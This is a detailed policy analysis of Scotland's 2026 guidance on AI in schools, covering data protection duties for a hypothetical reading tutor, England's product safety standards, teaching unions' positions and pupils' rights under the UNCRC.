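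The guardrail against AI decisions is therefore now much stricter than the law. Suppose a council let software alone decide which pupils got extra help with reading. The law before February would probably have prohibited this, as the guardrail does. Now it might be lawful if the software used no sensitive data and the council provided the safeguards, but it would still break the guardrail. Parents could insist on the safeguards, but they could not go to court to enforce the guardrail's ban, because it exists only in non-statutory guidance.

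### Buying the reading tutor

The data protection section ends with an eight-item compliance checklist. A council that wanted the tutor for its Primary 6 classes would have to work through every item. An independent school is its own data controller, so it would have to do the same work itself.

The first item is the lawful basis. The council would probably write down "public task" and a reason for each kind of data, including the recordings. The second is a privacy notice, which has to make sense to a ten-year-old and her parents. It might tell her that the tablet records her reading, that her teacher can see how she did, and that the company deletes the recording after 30 days. A council that doesn't know enough to write this notice isn't ready to buy the tool.

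The council next prepares a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks, and must consult its data protection officer on it. The law requires an assessment only where the risk is high, but the Scottish Government asks for one before a council introduces any AI tool that processes personal data. The law would almost certainly require one for the tutor anyway, because it uses new technology to build profiles of children. The assessment should cover bias. For example, speech recognition errors might lead the tutor to rate a child who speaks Scots, or whose first language is Polish, as a weak reader when she had read every word correctly. The council should ask the supplier for error rates for such children, which the supplier may never have measured. If the assessment shows a high risk that the council can't reduce, the UK GDPR requires it to consult the ICO before going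 ahead, a step the guidance omits.

The fourth item is a process for access requests and data breaches. Anyone can ask for a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them, and the council normally has a month to reply. Scots law presumes that a child can exercise this right from the age of 12, so a parent would usually make the request for a ten-year-old. To answer it, the council needs the supplier to be able to find the girl's recordings, answers and every estimate of her reading level. The 2025 Act put into statute the ability to "stop the clock" on the deadline, for example while the council asks what the parent wants, though Chambers expects this to have little practical effect. The council has 72 hours to report a serious breach to the ICO, and may hear of it only from the supplier.

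Then the council signs the data processing agreement. Small education companies often rent their language model from a larger AI company, so the council has to know who else will receive the data and make sure the same restrictions bind them.

The guidance tells councils to check whether the provider "stores" data outside the UK, and if so to rely on an adequacy decision (an official finding that the other country protects data well enough) or on approved contract clauses. Checking storage alone isn't enough, because the tutor could keep its recordings in London and still send each one to a model running in the United States. The 2025 Act also changed the official test for other countries, which is now whether their protection is materially lower than the UK's. This mostly matters to the ministers who approve countries. A council's main job is still to find out where the data go and what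 legal protection covers the transfer.

The last two items are staff training and record-keeping. Training affects the results. For example, if a teacher lets one child read on another's account because a tablet has run out of battery, the program's assessments of both children will be wrong.

Since 19 June 2026, councils have also had to follow new statutory rules on data protection complaints, which Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists among the reforms. The March checklist has no item for these rules. The Scottish Government has committed to reviewing the guidance to keep it up to date with national changes, and an item on complaints would be simple to add.

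### Who tests whether a tool works

The council could tick all eight boxes on the data protection checklist without learning whether the literacy tutor used as its example helps anyone to read. That is reasonable for a data protection checklist, but none of the teacher's six questions asks whether pupils learn more with the tool than without it. The first asks whether the AI's output will be an effective way for pupils to "demonstrate" their knowledge, skills or understanding, which suits a quiz better than a literacy tutor. Other questions cover supervision, suitability for the age group, the council's approval and privacy.

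The checklist's last question is whether the tool upholds children's rights. A teacher's honest answer would often be "don't know", and under the checklist's rule she should then not use the tool. But she will probably assume that the council checked this before approving it.

The Scottish Government writes in the introduction that AI products for education, and the companies that develop them, "must be evaluated" for their respect for rights and their fit with schools' ethical standards. It doesn't say who must do this or name a national test. Section 7 lists resources that have been vetted as safe, but these are learning materials and support for teachers, not approved classroom products. The clearest instruction is in the data protection section, where the government tells councils to review AI systems regularly for "compliance and effectiveness". This leaves councils to do the evaluation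 by default, with no set method or standard.

Councils can check a contract, but most would struggle to measure a tutor's effect on reading. Suppose the tutor improved scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest but worthwhile gain. A trial would need about 800 pupils, half of them without the tutor, to detect this reliably, and more if researchers had to randomly assign whole classes instead of individual children. Orkney has roughly 200 children in each year of primary school. A large city could run such a trial, but it has no good reason to do so alone when the results would be useful to everyone.

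Safety is also hard to judge from a supplier's paperwork. The Scottish Government's evidence included an audit of five generative AI tools used in UK education. The children's rights charity 5Rights produced the audit with the Digital Futures for Children centre, and its *Better EdTech Futures* describes it as one of only four pieces of research behind the impact assessment. According to the government's summary, the tools had the potential to help children learn, but the audit also found opaque data practices and commercial exploitation. Children had largely had no part in designing, governing or evaluating any of the five. Ministers took this as a reason to issue guidance. They could also have taken it as a reason to pay for the same kind of audit of the tools that Scottish schools use most.

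In a larger set of audits between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute assessed ten widely used education platforms in the UK. It similarly concluded that the current approach gives no reliable assurance that these systems are safe, lawful or appropriate for children, and it submitted the results to the House of Commons Education Committee. The institute used its own verification framework, so it may have an interest in finding that schools need more verification. Even so, two separate groups examined products that schools were already using and found problems that existing checks had not prevented.

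### England's standards for products

England, unlike Scotland, has a government description of what a safe AI product should do. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, subtitled "product safety standards", is mainly for the companies that develop AI products and supply them to schools. The department published it in January 2025 and expanded it on 19 January 2026, two months before the Scottish guidance appeared. England's then Education Secretary announced the changes in a speech, which the department published as *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. She referred to high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

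Suppose the reading tutor appeared as a cartoon owl called Rosie, who told each child "I think you're a brilliant reader!" Under the 2026 version of the standards, the supplier should drop the name and the character, because they suggest a person, and the program should avoid flattery and sentences that begin "I think". When a child gets stuck on a comprehension question, the tutor should start with a hint and show a full answer only after the child has made a real attempt. It should also have time limits that the child can't get round, although a teacher can override them if she records her reason.

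The Department for Education also expects suppliers to support their claims with robust and transparent evidence, test each new version before release and state where they will process data. The last requirement would apply to the tutor that stores recordings in London and sends them to America.

Scottish officials removed the word "chatbots" from their draft. The commissioner's concerns about chatbots were serious, but removing the word doesn't help a teacher assess a reading tutor that replies to pupils. English officials wrote pages of rules for chatbots, which at least give a teacher something to compare the tutor with.

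This approach has drawbacks, though. Products for pupils should detect signs of distress, including sudden increases in use at night, and report on how each learner engages with the system. To meet the standards, a reading tutor would have to monitor a ten-year-old's mood as well as her reading. The Department limits the data that suppliers may keep for this purpose, but the monitoring is still hard to reconcile with the Scottish advice to collect only what a council needs. Whether the extra monitoring is worthwhile probably depends on how freely the child can chat to the program. It looks excessive for a tutor that only listens to a child read set passages and asks set questions.

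England doesn't have a national test either. The standards leave suppliers responsible for showing that their products comply, and create no inspector or certificate. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the 2026 version but suspected that many tools in schools did not yet meet it. Suppliers may also be unsure what some of the standards require. The University of Oxford is developing an online resource with the Department to show how the standards apply in practice, and its *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in examples.

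England relies on separate programmes to test whether tools improve learning. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Education* mentions "EdTech testbeds" and trials of AI tutoring, which are meant to produce evidence about attainment that schools can use when choosing products. Scottish councils could use the results too, at least for products they also buy.

Scottish councils could also borrow the safety standards. These apply only to England, but a Scottish council could copy the relevant ones into its contract for a reading tutor, which would make them binding on that supplier. It would have to adapt them a little. For example, the English text refers to the ICO's position that "legitimate interest" is the likely lawful basis for generative AI products used by children. That may suit a company, but public authorities can't use this basis when they carry out their official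 tasks, so a council should keep to "public task" as its lawful basis.

### What MPs heard in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the Commons Education Committee heard evidence that school leaders and teachers in England were struggling to keep up with AI and wanted "much clearer rules of the road" on using it for teaching and learning (Jordan, 2026, *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance*). Witnesses called the Department for Education's current guidance "quite laissez-faire".

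None of the witnesses was there as a serving head teacher. The programme for the session, the Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026), lists two university researchers, an official of the teaching union NASUWT and a director from the National Institute of Teaching, followed by people from exam boards, the body that runs national tests and the exams regulator. Their account of school leaders' views may well be accurate, since several of them work with schools, but it is second-hand and not a survey. Two weeks later the committee's chair agreed with them, saying in the Tes interview *Helen Hayes* (2026) that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI.

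Schools have complained that England's approach is too loose about what teachers should do with AI in lessons. Its product standards are detailed, but they are mainly for suppliers. The Scottish guidance is arguably more useful here, because it lists acceptable and unacceptable uses for pupils and teachers. Head teachers in both countries still have to check whether a particular product is any good, or trust someone else to check.

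The UK government now seems to accept that the product standards aren't enough. In November, Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026) reported that the education minister Paul Waugh was working on a code of practice for education technology. He said schools wanted to be sure the products they bought were safe, and the government was also worried about platforms that use game-like features to keep children on screens. A code written for England's schools would not automatically cover Scotland's. If it led companies to change products they sell across the UK, Scottish pupils would also benefit, but their councils would have had no say in the rules.

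## Teachers' professional judgement and the union's role

Once a council has approved a product, the guidance lets the class teacher decide whether to use it. It justifies this by appealing to teachers' professional judgement, a phrase that appears in both forewords and most sections but not among the official definitions. In context, it means a teacher's trained decision about what suits particular pupils. For example, when a boy gets four out of ten in a fractions quiz, his teacher might see from his working that he understands fractions but misread the questions.

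The Scottish Government lists "replacing professional judgement with AI" as an unacceptable use, which it explains as depending too much on AI for assessments or decisions "without professional insight". This explanation is nearly circular, but the boy's case makes it clearer. If his teacher gave him another week of fractions because the software recommended it, without looking at his working, the software would have replaced her judgement.

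### What teachers get

The safety guardrail in the Scottish Government's guidance lets teachers decide "whether, when, and how" to use AI. "Whether" is the most important word because it lets a teacher say no. But the main statement of teachers' power, in the fifth guardrail, includes only "when and how", as did Gilruth's remarks at the launch. A head teacher who wanted all her staff to use AI could quote the shorter version, though that reading would be hard to justify given the rest of the document.

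The ban on using AI to monitor or analyse teachers' performance also covers AI outputs, so a manager may not judge a teacher using a report that AI produced for another purpose.

The guidance adds nothing new on teachers' conditions of service, such as pay, hours and duties. Employers must still negotiate any use of AI that affects these through the national or local negotiating committees. A council that offered teachers an optional marking tool probably wouldn't have to negotiate, but it would if it then cut their marking time because the tool was supposed to save two hours a week.

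Teachers' hours were already in dispute when the guidance was being finished. BBC News' *Teacher workload 'unfair and unhealthy', union says* reported that the EIS was set to ballot for strike action because the government had not reduced the time teachers spend in front of classes. According to the Scottish Secondary Teachers' Association's *Committee Report* (2026), the EIS and the government reached an agreement on 13 March 2026, after a week of daily meetings that included COSLA, the councils' association. The reduction will start in August 2027 in primary schools and August 2029 in secondary schools, each a year later than first proposed. If AI does save teachers time, the same parties will probably argue about who benefits.

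### The argument for leaving the choice to teachers

The Scottish Government gives its reasons for teachers' discretion in different places. Together, they amount to an argument that teachers should decide because they know their pupils, AI tools vary in quality, and teachers answer for the results.

The claim that teachers know their pupils is hard to dispute. A teacher may know, as nobody at the council does, that one girl writes more after talking through her ideas with a chatbot and that the girl beside her will copy whatever it produces. But the teacher may know very little about the chatbot. Gilruth acknowledges in the Scottish Government foreword that staff need support to build their knowledge, skills and confidence. Until they get that support, some will reject a useful tool because they have never tried it, and others will accept a poor one because it looks impressive.

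The Scottish Government's introduction describes AI tools for education as of "variable efficacy". This is a good reason not to require every teacher to use one, and teachers who can drop a bad tool give their pupils some protection. It is an equally good reason for someone else to test the tools first. Family doctors choose medicines for their patients, but only from those a regulator has assessed. Teachers have a similar choice of AI tools without a regulator to assess them, and experience in one classroom can't make up for that.

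A teacher who sends home a report containing an invented detail will have to answer to the parent, but she isn't the only one responsible. The Scottish Government reminds councils that they are legally responsible for pupils' data. If councils share the responsibility, they have a fair claim to share the decision about which tools to use, which is roughly what council approval gives them. Teachers' accountability for the results is a better argument against requiring them to use AI, because it would be unfair to blame a teacher for the mistakes of a tool she had been made to use.

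#### The pupils' entitlement

The most serious objection is that pupils are themselves entitled to learn about and use AI. In its definitions, the Scottish Government adds that there "must be an attempt" to build AI literacy into the whole curriculum. The argument above concerns how well a teacher can choose methods for her class, and does not show that she should decide whether the children learn about AI at all.

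The two can mostly be reconciled, because a teacher doesn't have to use AI to teach about it. A modern studies class can discuss how faked images spread during an election without using a chatbot. The entitlement also seems to apply to a pupil's schooling as a whole, not to every class. In its answer about pupils who object to AI, the Scottish Government writes that children should have an opportunity to learn about it "within their school experience".

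That works reasonably well in a secondary school, where a pupil has perhaps ten teachers and only a few need to be willing. It works less well in a primary school, where one teacher takes the class for most of the week. If she declines and no colleague steps in, the entitlement to learn *about* AI should probably take priority, since teachers don't normally get to leave out part of the curriculum. Using AI to teach fractions is a choice of method, so her discretion should take priority there. The entitlement to *use* AI is harder to classify as curriculum or method, and the guidance doesn't settle it.

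### Where the choice runs out

The guidance includes the question "Can I decide not to use AI in my practice?" The Scottish Government answers that teachers are "empowered" to decide, but adds that AI is increasingly present in education and that teachers' professional standards include proficiency with digital technologies. The natural reading is that teachers may refuse to use AI but should know enough about it to have a reason. Nothing in the answer suggests that refusing would in itself breach the standards.

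A teacher's position is weaker if the head teacher tells her to use an AI tool anyway. She could quote the guidance, but it isn't binding, so she would have to rely on her contract and whatever the union had negotiated. She would be wise to call her union representative before refusing.

In effect, the guidance lets teachers refuse to use AI but gives them no right to use it. A French teacher whose council bars chatbots has to follow that policy, even though the Scottish Government lists language practice with AI as an acceptable use for pupils. A council's ban also does more damage to pupils' entitlement than one teacher's refusal, because no other teacher at the school can make up for it. The French teacher's best chance of changing the policy may be through her union, since councils should consult the unions when they update their policies on digital technology.

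#### AI that arrives in an update

Teachers' discretion also depends on knowing that the AI is there. In its foreword to the Scottish Government document, the EIS points out that generative AI is now part of mainstream platforms and devices. For example, a school's reporting system might start to suggest a comment for each pupil after an update. A teacher could ignore the suggestions, but she couldn't stop the system from processing her pupils' marks to produce them.

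For administrative tasks, including progress reports, the checklist includes the question of whether pupils and parents know that an AI tool is involved. A teacher who doesn't know shouldn't use AI for the task, but she may have no other way to file her reports. The practical answer is to use the reporting system, write her own comments and ask the council what has changed.

Under the guardrail, teachers "should" be aware of AI in existing products, although the supplier and the council will usually know first. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* offers a practical remedy, a model letter in which a local union asks the employer to list every AI program in use or planned, with what each one does and what data it collects. The American law behind the letter doesn't apply in Scotland, but a union representative could ask a council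 the same questions.

#### A dashboard that compares teachers

The Scottish Government lists analysing pupils' progress as an acceptable use of AI, so a maths department can use a dashboard to see which pupils are stuck on percentages. The same software can easily show average progress by class, and because each class has one maths teacher, comparing classes this way also ranks their teachers.

Because the ban covers outputs, a head teacher can't use the chart to judge her staff, even if the council bought the dashboard purely to help pupils. She can presumably use it to see that one class needs an extra classroom assistant. But she will also know whose class it is, and will remember that when she next discusses the teacher's work with him. It would be safer for the council to have the supplier hide the comparison from managers.

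The comparison would often be wrong anyway. If two equally good teachers each had 25 randomly assigned pupils, and individual pupils' progress scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would put the class averages at least three points apart more than a quarter of the time. Real classes aren't random, so differences in pupils' circumstances would add to the problem.

If the head teacher worked out the same averages in an ordinary spreadsheet, without AI, the ban would not apply, although the effect on the teacher would be the same. The ban also makes no exception for teachers who analyse their own work. Read literally, it would prevent a teacher who recorded her own lesson from asking an AI system how much of it she had spent talking.

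NASUWT, a UK-wide teaching union, handles AI monitoring of teachers better in its principles for AI than the Scottish guidance does. It opposes using AI to judge a teacher's practice for "high-stakes punitive purposes". Where a tool makes monitoring possible, the union says the teacher should control the information, which should be used only for her own reflection and development. The Scottish ban is simpler to quote in a meeting, but the next version of the guidance could usefully adopt NASUWT's exception.

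### Why a union helped to write it

The immediate reason for the co-authorship is the joint commitment that Gilruth and Bradley made in Reykjavik, but both sides also had something to gain. In its manifesto for the Scottish election, the EIS (2026) reports having more than 60,000 members, over 80 per cent of teachers and lecturers. Ministers don't employ teachers and had chosen to issue advice without legal force. Such guidance only has an effect if teachers take it seriously, and they are more likely to do so if their own union recommends it. Co-authorship also made it difficult for the EIS to attack the guidance.

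The union got the teachers' veto, the ban on monitoring and a written assurance that existing agreements still stand. It also got consultation on council and school policies and a promise, in the Scottish Government's chapter on context, to review the guidance in collaboration with teaching unions and others. The EIS's *Programme for Government must Deliver for Young People and Scottish Education* notes that Màiri McAllan has since become Education Secretary. She did not make the promise to review the guidance but will be responsible for keeping it.

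Parents might reasonably question whether a union should help write the rules for its members' work. One of the two absolute bans in the guardrails protects teachers from scrutiny, and no parents' or pupils' organisation was a joint author. The ban can also benefit pupils, because teachers graded by software may start to teach whatever it measures. Still, it looks like the clearest example of the union's influence, and a text written with parents might have said more about how schools should identify poor teaching.

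The EIS got only part of what it wanted. On 14 January 2026, when the guidance was nearly complete, the EIS and eight other unions issued a joint statement, *An urgent call for educator voice in AI and EdTech*. They wanted educators and their unions to be partners in buying technology, with the time and authority to reject proposals and the power to pause or end the use of a tool over strong concerns. In its foreword, the union also calls for a representative teacher voice in procurement. The guardrails offer much less than this, providing for consultation on policies and teachers' input into evaluation. An EIS member can keep an AI tutor out of her own lessons, but the guidance gives the union no power to stop the council from buying it for other teachers' lessons.

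### EIS policy and the June 2026 motion

Well before ChatGPT, the union was wary of technology replacing staff. Tes' *Union to 'strongly resist' tech that replaces teachers* previewed an annual meeting at which the East Renfrewshire branch also wanted an investigation into products such as Google Classroom. By 2024 the concerns were more specific. EIS's *Motions and Amendments* (2024) includes a proposal from the union's Council, its governing body between annual meetings, to challenge reliance on "narrow attainment data and algorithmic standardised testing". The Highland branch wanted an investigation into AI deepfakes made to harass staff.

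In June 2025, three months after Reykjavik, the EIS annual meeting passed another East Renfrewshire motion. It instructed Council to survey members on their use of AI at work, report the findings and issue guidance. The national guidance was therefore being prepared while the union was supposed to be surveying its members.

The EIS Council brought a motion on AI to the union's annual meeting in Dundee, held from 4 to 6 June 2026. About 350 people can vote at this meeting, which the EIS (2026) describes as its main decision-making body. The motion reaffirmed that the use of AI in education must rest on ethical principles, underpinned by equity, and that teaching unions should be central to any agreement on those principles. It also proposed advising members and representatives on the national guidance and looking at how to support members with professional learning.

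In its amendment on the environment, the Edinburgh branch asked only for an attempt to understand AI's impact and for a link to a 2025 United Nations information centre report on AI's energy use, without asking anyone to use less AI.

On 20 June, two weeks after the meeting, the union's list of education motions still showed no results. EIS's *Equality Motions 2026* (2026), from the same meeting, marked all six of its motions as carried. The AI motion probably passed too, since Council proposed it and it mostly repeated existing policy. Whether the amendment passed is less certain, because Council sometimes opposes branches' amendments, as it did with two in 2024.

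The most definite advice the union has promised members is the set of short videos on the guardrails. These may help teachers who haven't read the document, but representatives will need more detailed advice on what to do when a head teacher orders staff to use a tool, a dashboard ranks classes, or a council says that software has freed up two hours a week.

### Other unions' positions

NASUWT would go further on negotiation than the guidance does. It wants employers to negotiate and agree with the recognised unions any decision to buy, introduce or continue using AI, whether or not the tool changes anyone's conditions of service. It also wants a workload assessment and the removal of an existing task whenever AI creates a new one. For instance, teachers who had to check 30 AI-written reports would stop doing something else that took as long. The Scottish guidance has no such rule, although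 checking AI output is one of the main jobs it gives teachers.

The SSTA, which represents secondary teachers, was not among the nine unions that signed the January statement. In a speech to its congress on 8 May, its general secretary called for teachers to be "trusted to teach" (SSTA, 2026). This general appeal fits well with leaving decisions about AI to teachers, but it is not a policy on AI.

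The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which has 117,000 members, takes a very different position from the EIS. It wants the state's public schools and colleges to avoid AI until people "fully understand" the harm it could do, though it specifically demands only a moratorium on generative AI products that pupils use in schools. The union's toolkit also contains a model policy for approving AI, which local branches can propose with the moratorium or instead of it, so the union has evidently prepared for not getting one.

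Both unions regard teaching as a human relationship and want to protect teachers' judgement, but they differ on what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. The EIS accepted guidance that lets schools use AI, with safeguards, as the research comes in. The Massachusetts union wants schools to wait, partly because it fears for children's ability to think independently and partly because it distrusts the companies. It calls "AI literacy" a "Trojan Horse", whereas the Scottish guidance treats learning about AI as something schools owe pupils.

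Waiting has an advantage, since schools find it hard to remove a product once lessons depend on it. But a moratorium overrides teachers who have good reasons to use AI with their classes, which is hard to reconcile with the union's own demand for "professional autonomy and instructional discretion". Nobody may ever *fully* understand the risks, because AI changes faster than researchers can follow a group of children through school. The moratorium would be easier to defend if it included a test for when it should end.

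European unions also disagree about this. Education International's *Education unions demand a human centred AI* (2026) reports on a meeting in Madrid that June. Lorenzo Alberca Garcia of the Spanish union STES-I wanted to pause AI until its effects on learning were known "for sure". Teresa Esperabé, who leads another Spanish union, FECCOO, was asking her education ministry to write a guide with union representatives involved, much as the EIS had already done in Scotland. In November, ETUCE (2026), the European committee of education unions, launched a handbook to help its members develop their own AI strategies.

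## Children's rights and children's views

The guidance lets teachers decline to use AI but gives pupils no comparable freedom. Pupils rely mainly on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), which Scotland brought into its own law in July 2024.

### The rights behind the guidance

The Scottish Government writes that the child's best interests "must be a primary consideration" when anyone decides whether and how to use AI in schools. The phrase comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The word "a" means that a school must consider the child's interests but can also weigh money, teachers' time and other pupils' needs. For example, it could reasonably turn down a writing tool that would help one pupil slightly and cost as much as a classroom assistant.

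In the guidance's chapter on context, the Scottish Government says that decisions on AI must respect children's rights to privacy, non-discrimination, safety and participation. Participation mostly means the right in Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A child who can form a view has the right to express it freely on anything that affects her, and adults must give it "due weight" for her age and maturity. A 15-year-old's reasoned objection to a program should therefore count for more than a six-year-old's passing dislike of it, but Article 12 doesn't give either child the right to make the decision.

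These rights can conflict. A speech-to-text program may let a girl with cerebral palsy write her own essays, which supports her right to education, but it also records her voice every day. Schools should always ask pupils about such technology, and the girl may be the best judge of whether the program is worth the loss of privacy.

### What the 2024 Act changed

Since July 2024, section 6 of the UNCRC (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act 2024 has made it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with the convention's requirements when it carries out a "relevant function". Before then, the convention bound the UK in international law, but a child in Scotland couldn't win a case simply by showing that her council had broken it. Now she can take the authority to court, and the Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland, an independent official who promotes children's rights, can bring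 or join a case. The time limit is normally a year, or three months for a judicial review, but time before the child turns 18 doesn't count. Before choosing a remedy, the court must, if practicable, ask the child whether she thinks it would work.

The definition of "relevant function" is the difficulty for schools. The function must be one that the Scottish Parliament could give the authority, and it must come from an Act of that Parliament, regulations made under such an Act, or the common law. Councils run schools under the Education (Scotland) Act 1980, which the UK Parliament passed before the Scottish Parliament existed. The 2024 Act's explanatory notes give the 1980 Act as an example of a law whose functions fall outside the duty, even where the Scottish Parliament has since added words to the 1980 Act.

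Georghiou reads the law the same way in *The Children (Withdrawal from Religious Education and Amendment of UNCRC Compatibility Duty)*, a Scottish Parliament briefing on a bill about religious education. If a council made every 13-year-old use an AI maths program without asking any of them, it might well be disregarding Article 12. But if the council's power to do so came from the 1980 Act, nobody could sue it under the 2024 Act.

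A pupil might have a better chance under the *Standards in Scotland's Schools etc. Act 2000*. Section 2 requires councils to direct education to the development of each child's personality, talents and abilities, and to have "due regard", so far as is reasonably practicable, to the child's views in decisions that significantly affect them. One homework task with a chatbot probably doesn't affect a child significantly, but a year of maths on an AI program might. This duty binds councils whether or not the 2024 Act applies. Because the 2000 Act is an Act of the Scottish Parliament, a lawyer could also argue that the duty brings the decision within the 2024 Act, though the council would reply that it had introduced the program under the 1980 Act.

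In *What's Next for UNCRC Litigation in Scotland?*, Hall (2026) takes a broader view of the 2024 Act. After reviewing the first three cases for the law firm Lawmanity, Hall concludes that the Act covers how public authorities use their discretion, wherever the power comes from. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of section 6. None of the three cases was about schools, which Hall lists among the areas where future cases may arise. Until a court decides a case about schools, the wording of section 6 is the safer guide.

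The Scottish Human Rights Commission (2026) also reads the Act narrowly. In August it wrote to UK ministers about an "accountability gap" in education, housing, care and criminal justice, which it traces to a Supreme Court ruling on an earlier version of the bill. The Scottish Parliament could close the gap piece by piece by re-passing the old laws as its own, but the commission prefers a single solution agreed with the UK government. The Scottish Government had promised to review the legislation if talks made no meaningful progress by November 2026.

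The guidance does not mention this gap. The Scottish Government tells councils to consider their legal responsibilities, "including those under the UNCRC", and a head teacher would probably conclude that any breach of a child's convention rights is unlawful. This mistake is unlikely to hurt pupils. Harris (2026), who directs Together, an alliance of more than 600 organisations and individuals that work for children's rights, writes in *World Children's Day, Incorporating the UNCRC* that families and frontline staff already use the Act to challenge decisions without going to court. Most disputes about AI in a classroom are too small for a court, and a parent may get a better hearing from a head teacher by quoting Article 12 than by saying only that her son is unhappy.

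### What children told the researchers

Nobody has to follow the guidance, but ministers did have to publish an assessment of how it affects children's rights. The Scottish Government's *First Children's Rights Scheme* explains that section 17 of the 2024 Act requires one for any strategic decision about children's rights and wellbeing. The Scottish Government's assessment uses evidence from roughly 380 children and young people, in four groups:

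- 87 children aged 7 to 11, from schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and Stirling, took part in *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2024). Children's Parliament, a charity that involves children in public decisions, ran it with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI.
- More than 200 pupils aged 11 to 18 took part in *Learning Beyond Boundaries*, the project for the councils' education directors.
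- 22 young people aged 13 to 18 attended workshops in 2024 for a research programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides. They came from a secondary school in Edinburgh, an Edinburgh school for pupils with additional support needs, and a school in Norfolk, England.
- 70 people aged 7 to 25 joined the government's discussions on education reform in autumn 2025.

The primary pupils and the people in the reform discussions were clear that AI can't replace teachers. The primary pupils were optimistic that it could help with learning and teachers' workload, but thought it could not replace human contact for wellbeing and pastoral care. They also worried that it would not suit neurodivergent children. The secondary pupils in *Learning Beyond Boundaries* wanted AI to take on administrative work so that teachers would have more time for them.

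Children also wanted to learn about AI. The primary pupils thought lessons on AI and their rights would help keep them safe. *How Scottish schools are being equipped for AI-based learning* (Kanwal, 2025) reports that the secondary pupils wanted to study the basics, ethics and safety of AI at the start of secondary school and to practise with the tools. The curriculum guardrail largely covers what they asked for.

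The primary pupils got less of what they wanted on privacy. They disliked extensive data collection and wanted control over consent, especially before anyone shared their data with outsiders. But the Scottish Government tells councils that consent is "rarely appropriate" as the legal basis for using data. There are sound legal reasons for that, but pupils who asked for control will mostly get a notice of what the council has decided.

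The workshop group was the most critical. Its members were strongly concerned about the environment, the misuse of other people's creative work, and threats to creativity and future jobs. They also complained that AI created extra work. They wanted to be able to opt out without being disadvantaged in their education.

Workshops and discussions are a good way to find out what worries children, but they can't show how many share a worry. In the government's summary, the request to opt out comes only from the 22 workshop participants, some of whom were at school in England. Even if a survey found that most pupils don't mind using AI, that wouldn't be a strong reason to refuse the request, since an opt-out is mainly for the minority who do mind.

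In the remaining study, a 2025 audit, Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone checked five generative AI tools against rights in the convention. They found commercial exploitation, some of it from adult websites. Scotland had already set a higher standard for involving children in design than these tools met. According to *The Principles for AI in Scotland*, the national AI strategy adopted guidance from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, under which children should contribute to the development and use of AI. A school can consult its pupils about a product, but this does not make up for a supplier's failure to consult children.

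### What changed in the draft

Officials started the rights assessment five months into drafting, so it was a check on an existing text. The Children's Commissioner and Children's Parliament both broadly supported the draft but asked for changes. The Scottish Government lists its revisions in the assessment:

| What they asked for | Who asked | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer references to children's rights and the UNCRC | Both | Strengthened the references and wrote that decisions on AI must respect children's rights |
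| A say for children in how classes use AI | Children's Parliament | Added advice to consult pupils, information in child-friendly language, and an answer about pupils who object |
| More on the environmental impact of generative AI | Children's Parliament | Added a mention to the questions and answers |
| Attention to the risks of AI tools, including chatbots | Commissioner | Removed references to chatbots |
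| Teachers who understand emerging risks | Commissioner | Added that teachers should have support to understand them |
| Explicit mention of AI companies' impact on human rights | Commissioner | Listed no specific change, though the introduction calls for evaluation of companies' respect for rights |

The chatbot change looks mostly like a change of vocabulary. The Scottish Government still names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which most people would call chatbots. Its examples of acceptable use include pupils asking AI to explain a concept more simply or comment on a draft, which are typical chatbot uses. A teacher would probably allow the same activities with or without the word in the text.

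The Commissioner was also concerned that the draft suggested wider use of chatbots in classrooms. Officials may have deleted that suggestion as well as the word, which would have removed some encouragement. But they did not add a warning, so a teacher reading the published version can't tell that the government had doubts.

A 12-year-old who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis may then ask it why her friends are ignoring her. The first question is a good example of acceptable use, but the guidance gives teachers no specific advice about the second. The government could have drawn on the workshops, where young people had complained about AI that imitates human friendliness. Adding a sentence that advised teachers to discuss this with their classes would have been a better response to the Commissioner than the deletion.

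### When a pupil objects

A 14-year-old might refuse to ask a chatbot for feedback on his short story because he believes its developer trained it on novels without paying the writers. Under the answer the Scottish Government added, the school should take his concern seriously and handle it under its existing policy on pupils' concerns. The school could listen carefully, explain why it disagreed, and tell him to use the chatbot anyway. That might satisfy Article 12, but the young people in the workshops wanted much more.

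The University of Edinburgh's handbook for teachers, *Teach AI Literacy*, has a stronger rule than the national guidance. As Kanwal summarises it, schools should provide suitable generative AI tools but should not require children to use them if they have principled objections, such as concerns about privacy, the environment or copyright. The boy would clearly qualify. Judy Robertson and colleagues wrote the handbook in collaboration with the Scottish Government, among others, and launched it in May 2025, ten months before the national guidance. The guidance refers teachers to the website that hosts the handbook, but the government does not explain why its own rule on objections is weaker and less clear.

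One possible reason is that pupils don't normally choose how they learn. The same issue arose in the debate on religious education. Georghiou reports the argument that the convention gives no right to withdraw from any part of the curriculum, and the government's worry that letting pupils withdraw from religious and moral education "might set an unwelcome precedent". If one pupil could refuse to use AI on principle, another might refuse to dissect a heart or read a novel they found offensive.

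The law that followed suggests a way to limit the precedent. The 2026 Act on withdrawal from religious education ends parents' right to withdraw children from religious instruction, once ministers bring that part into force. It keeps their right to withdraw children from religious observance, such as worship at an assembly, and requires schools to give those children "suitable and purposeful educational activity" instead. Schools could treat AI in much the same way. The boy would learn how chatbots work and discuss copyright with the class, but he wouldn't have to use a chatbot.

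Under the Edinburgh rule, teachers would still have to judge which objections are principled, and a pupil might say "privacy" to get out of work. This hardly matters for a short task if the alternative takes as much effort, such as exchanging stories with a classmate and writing comments. An objection to a maths program that the class uses all year is harder to accommodate, because the teacher would have to set and mark separate work for one pupil.

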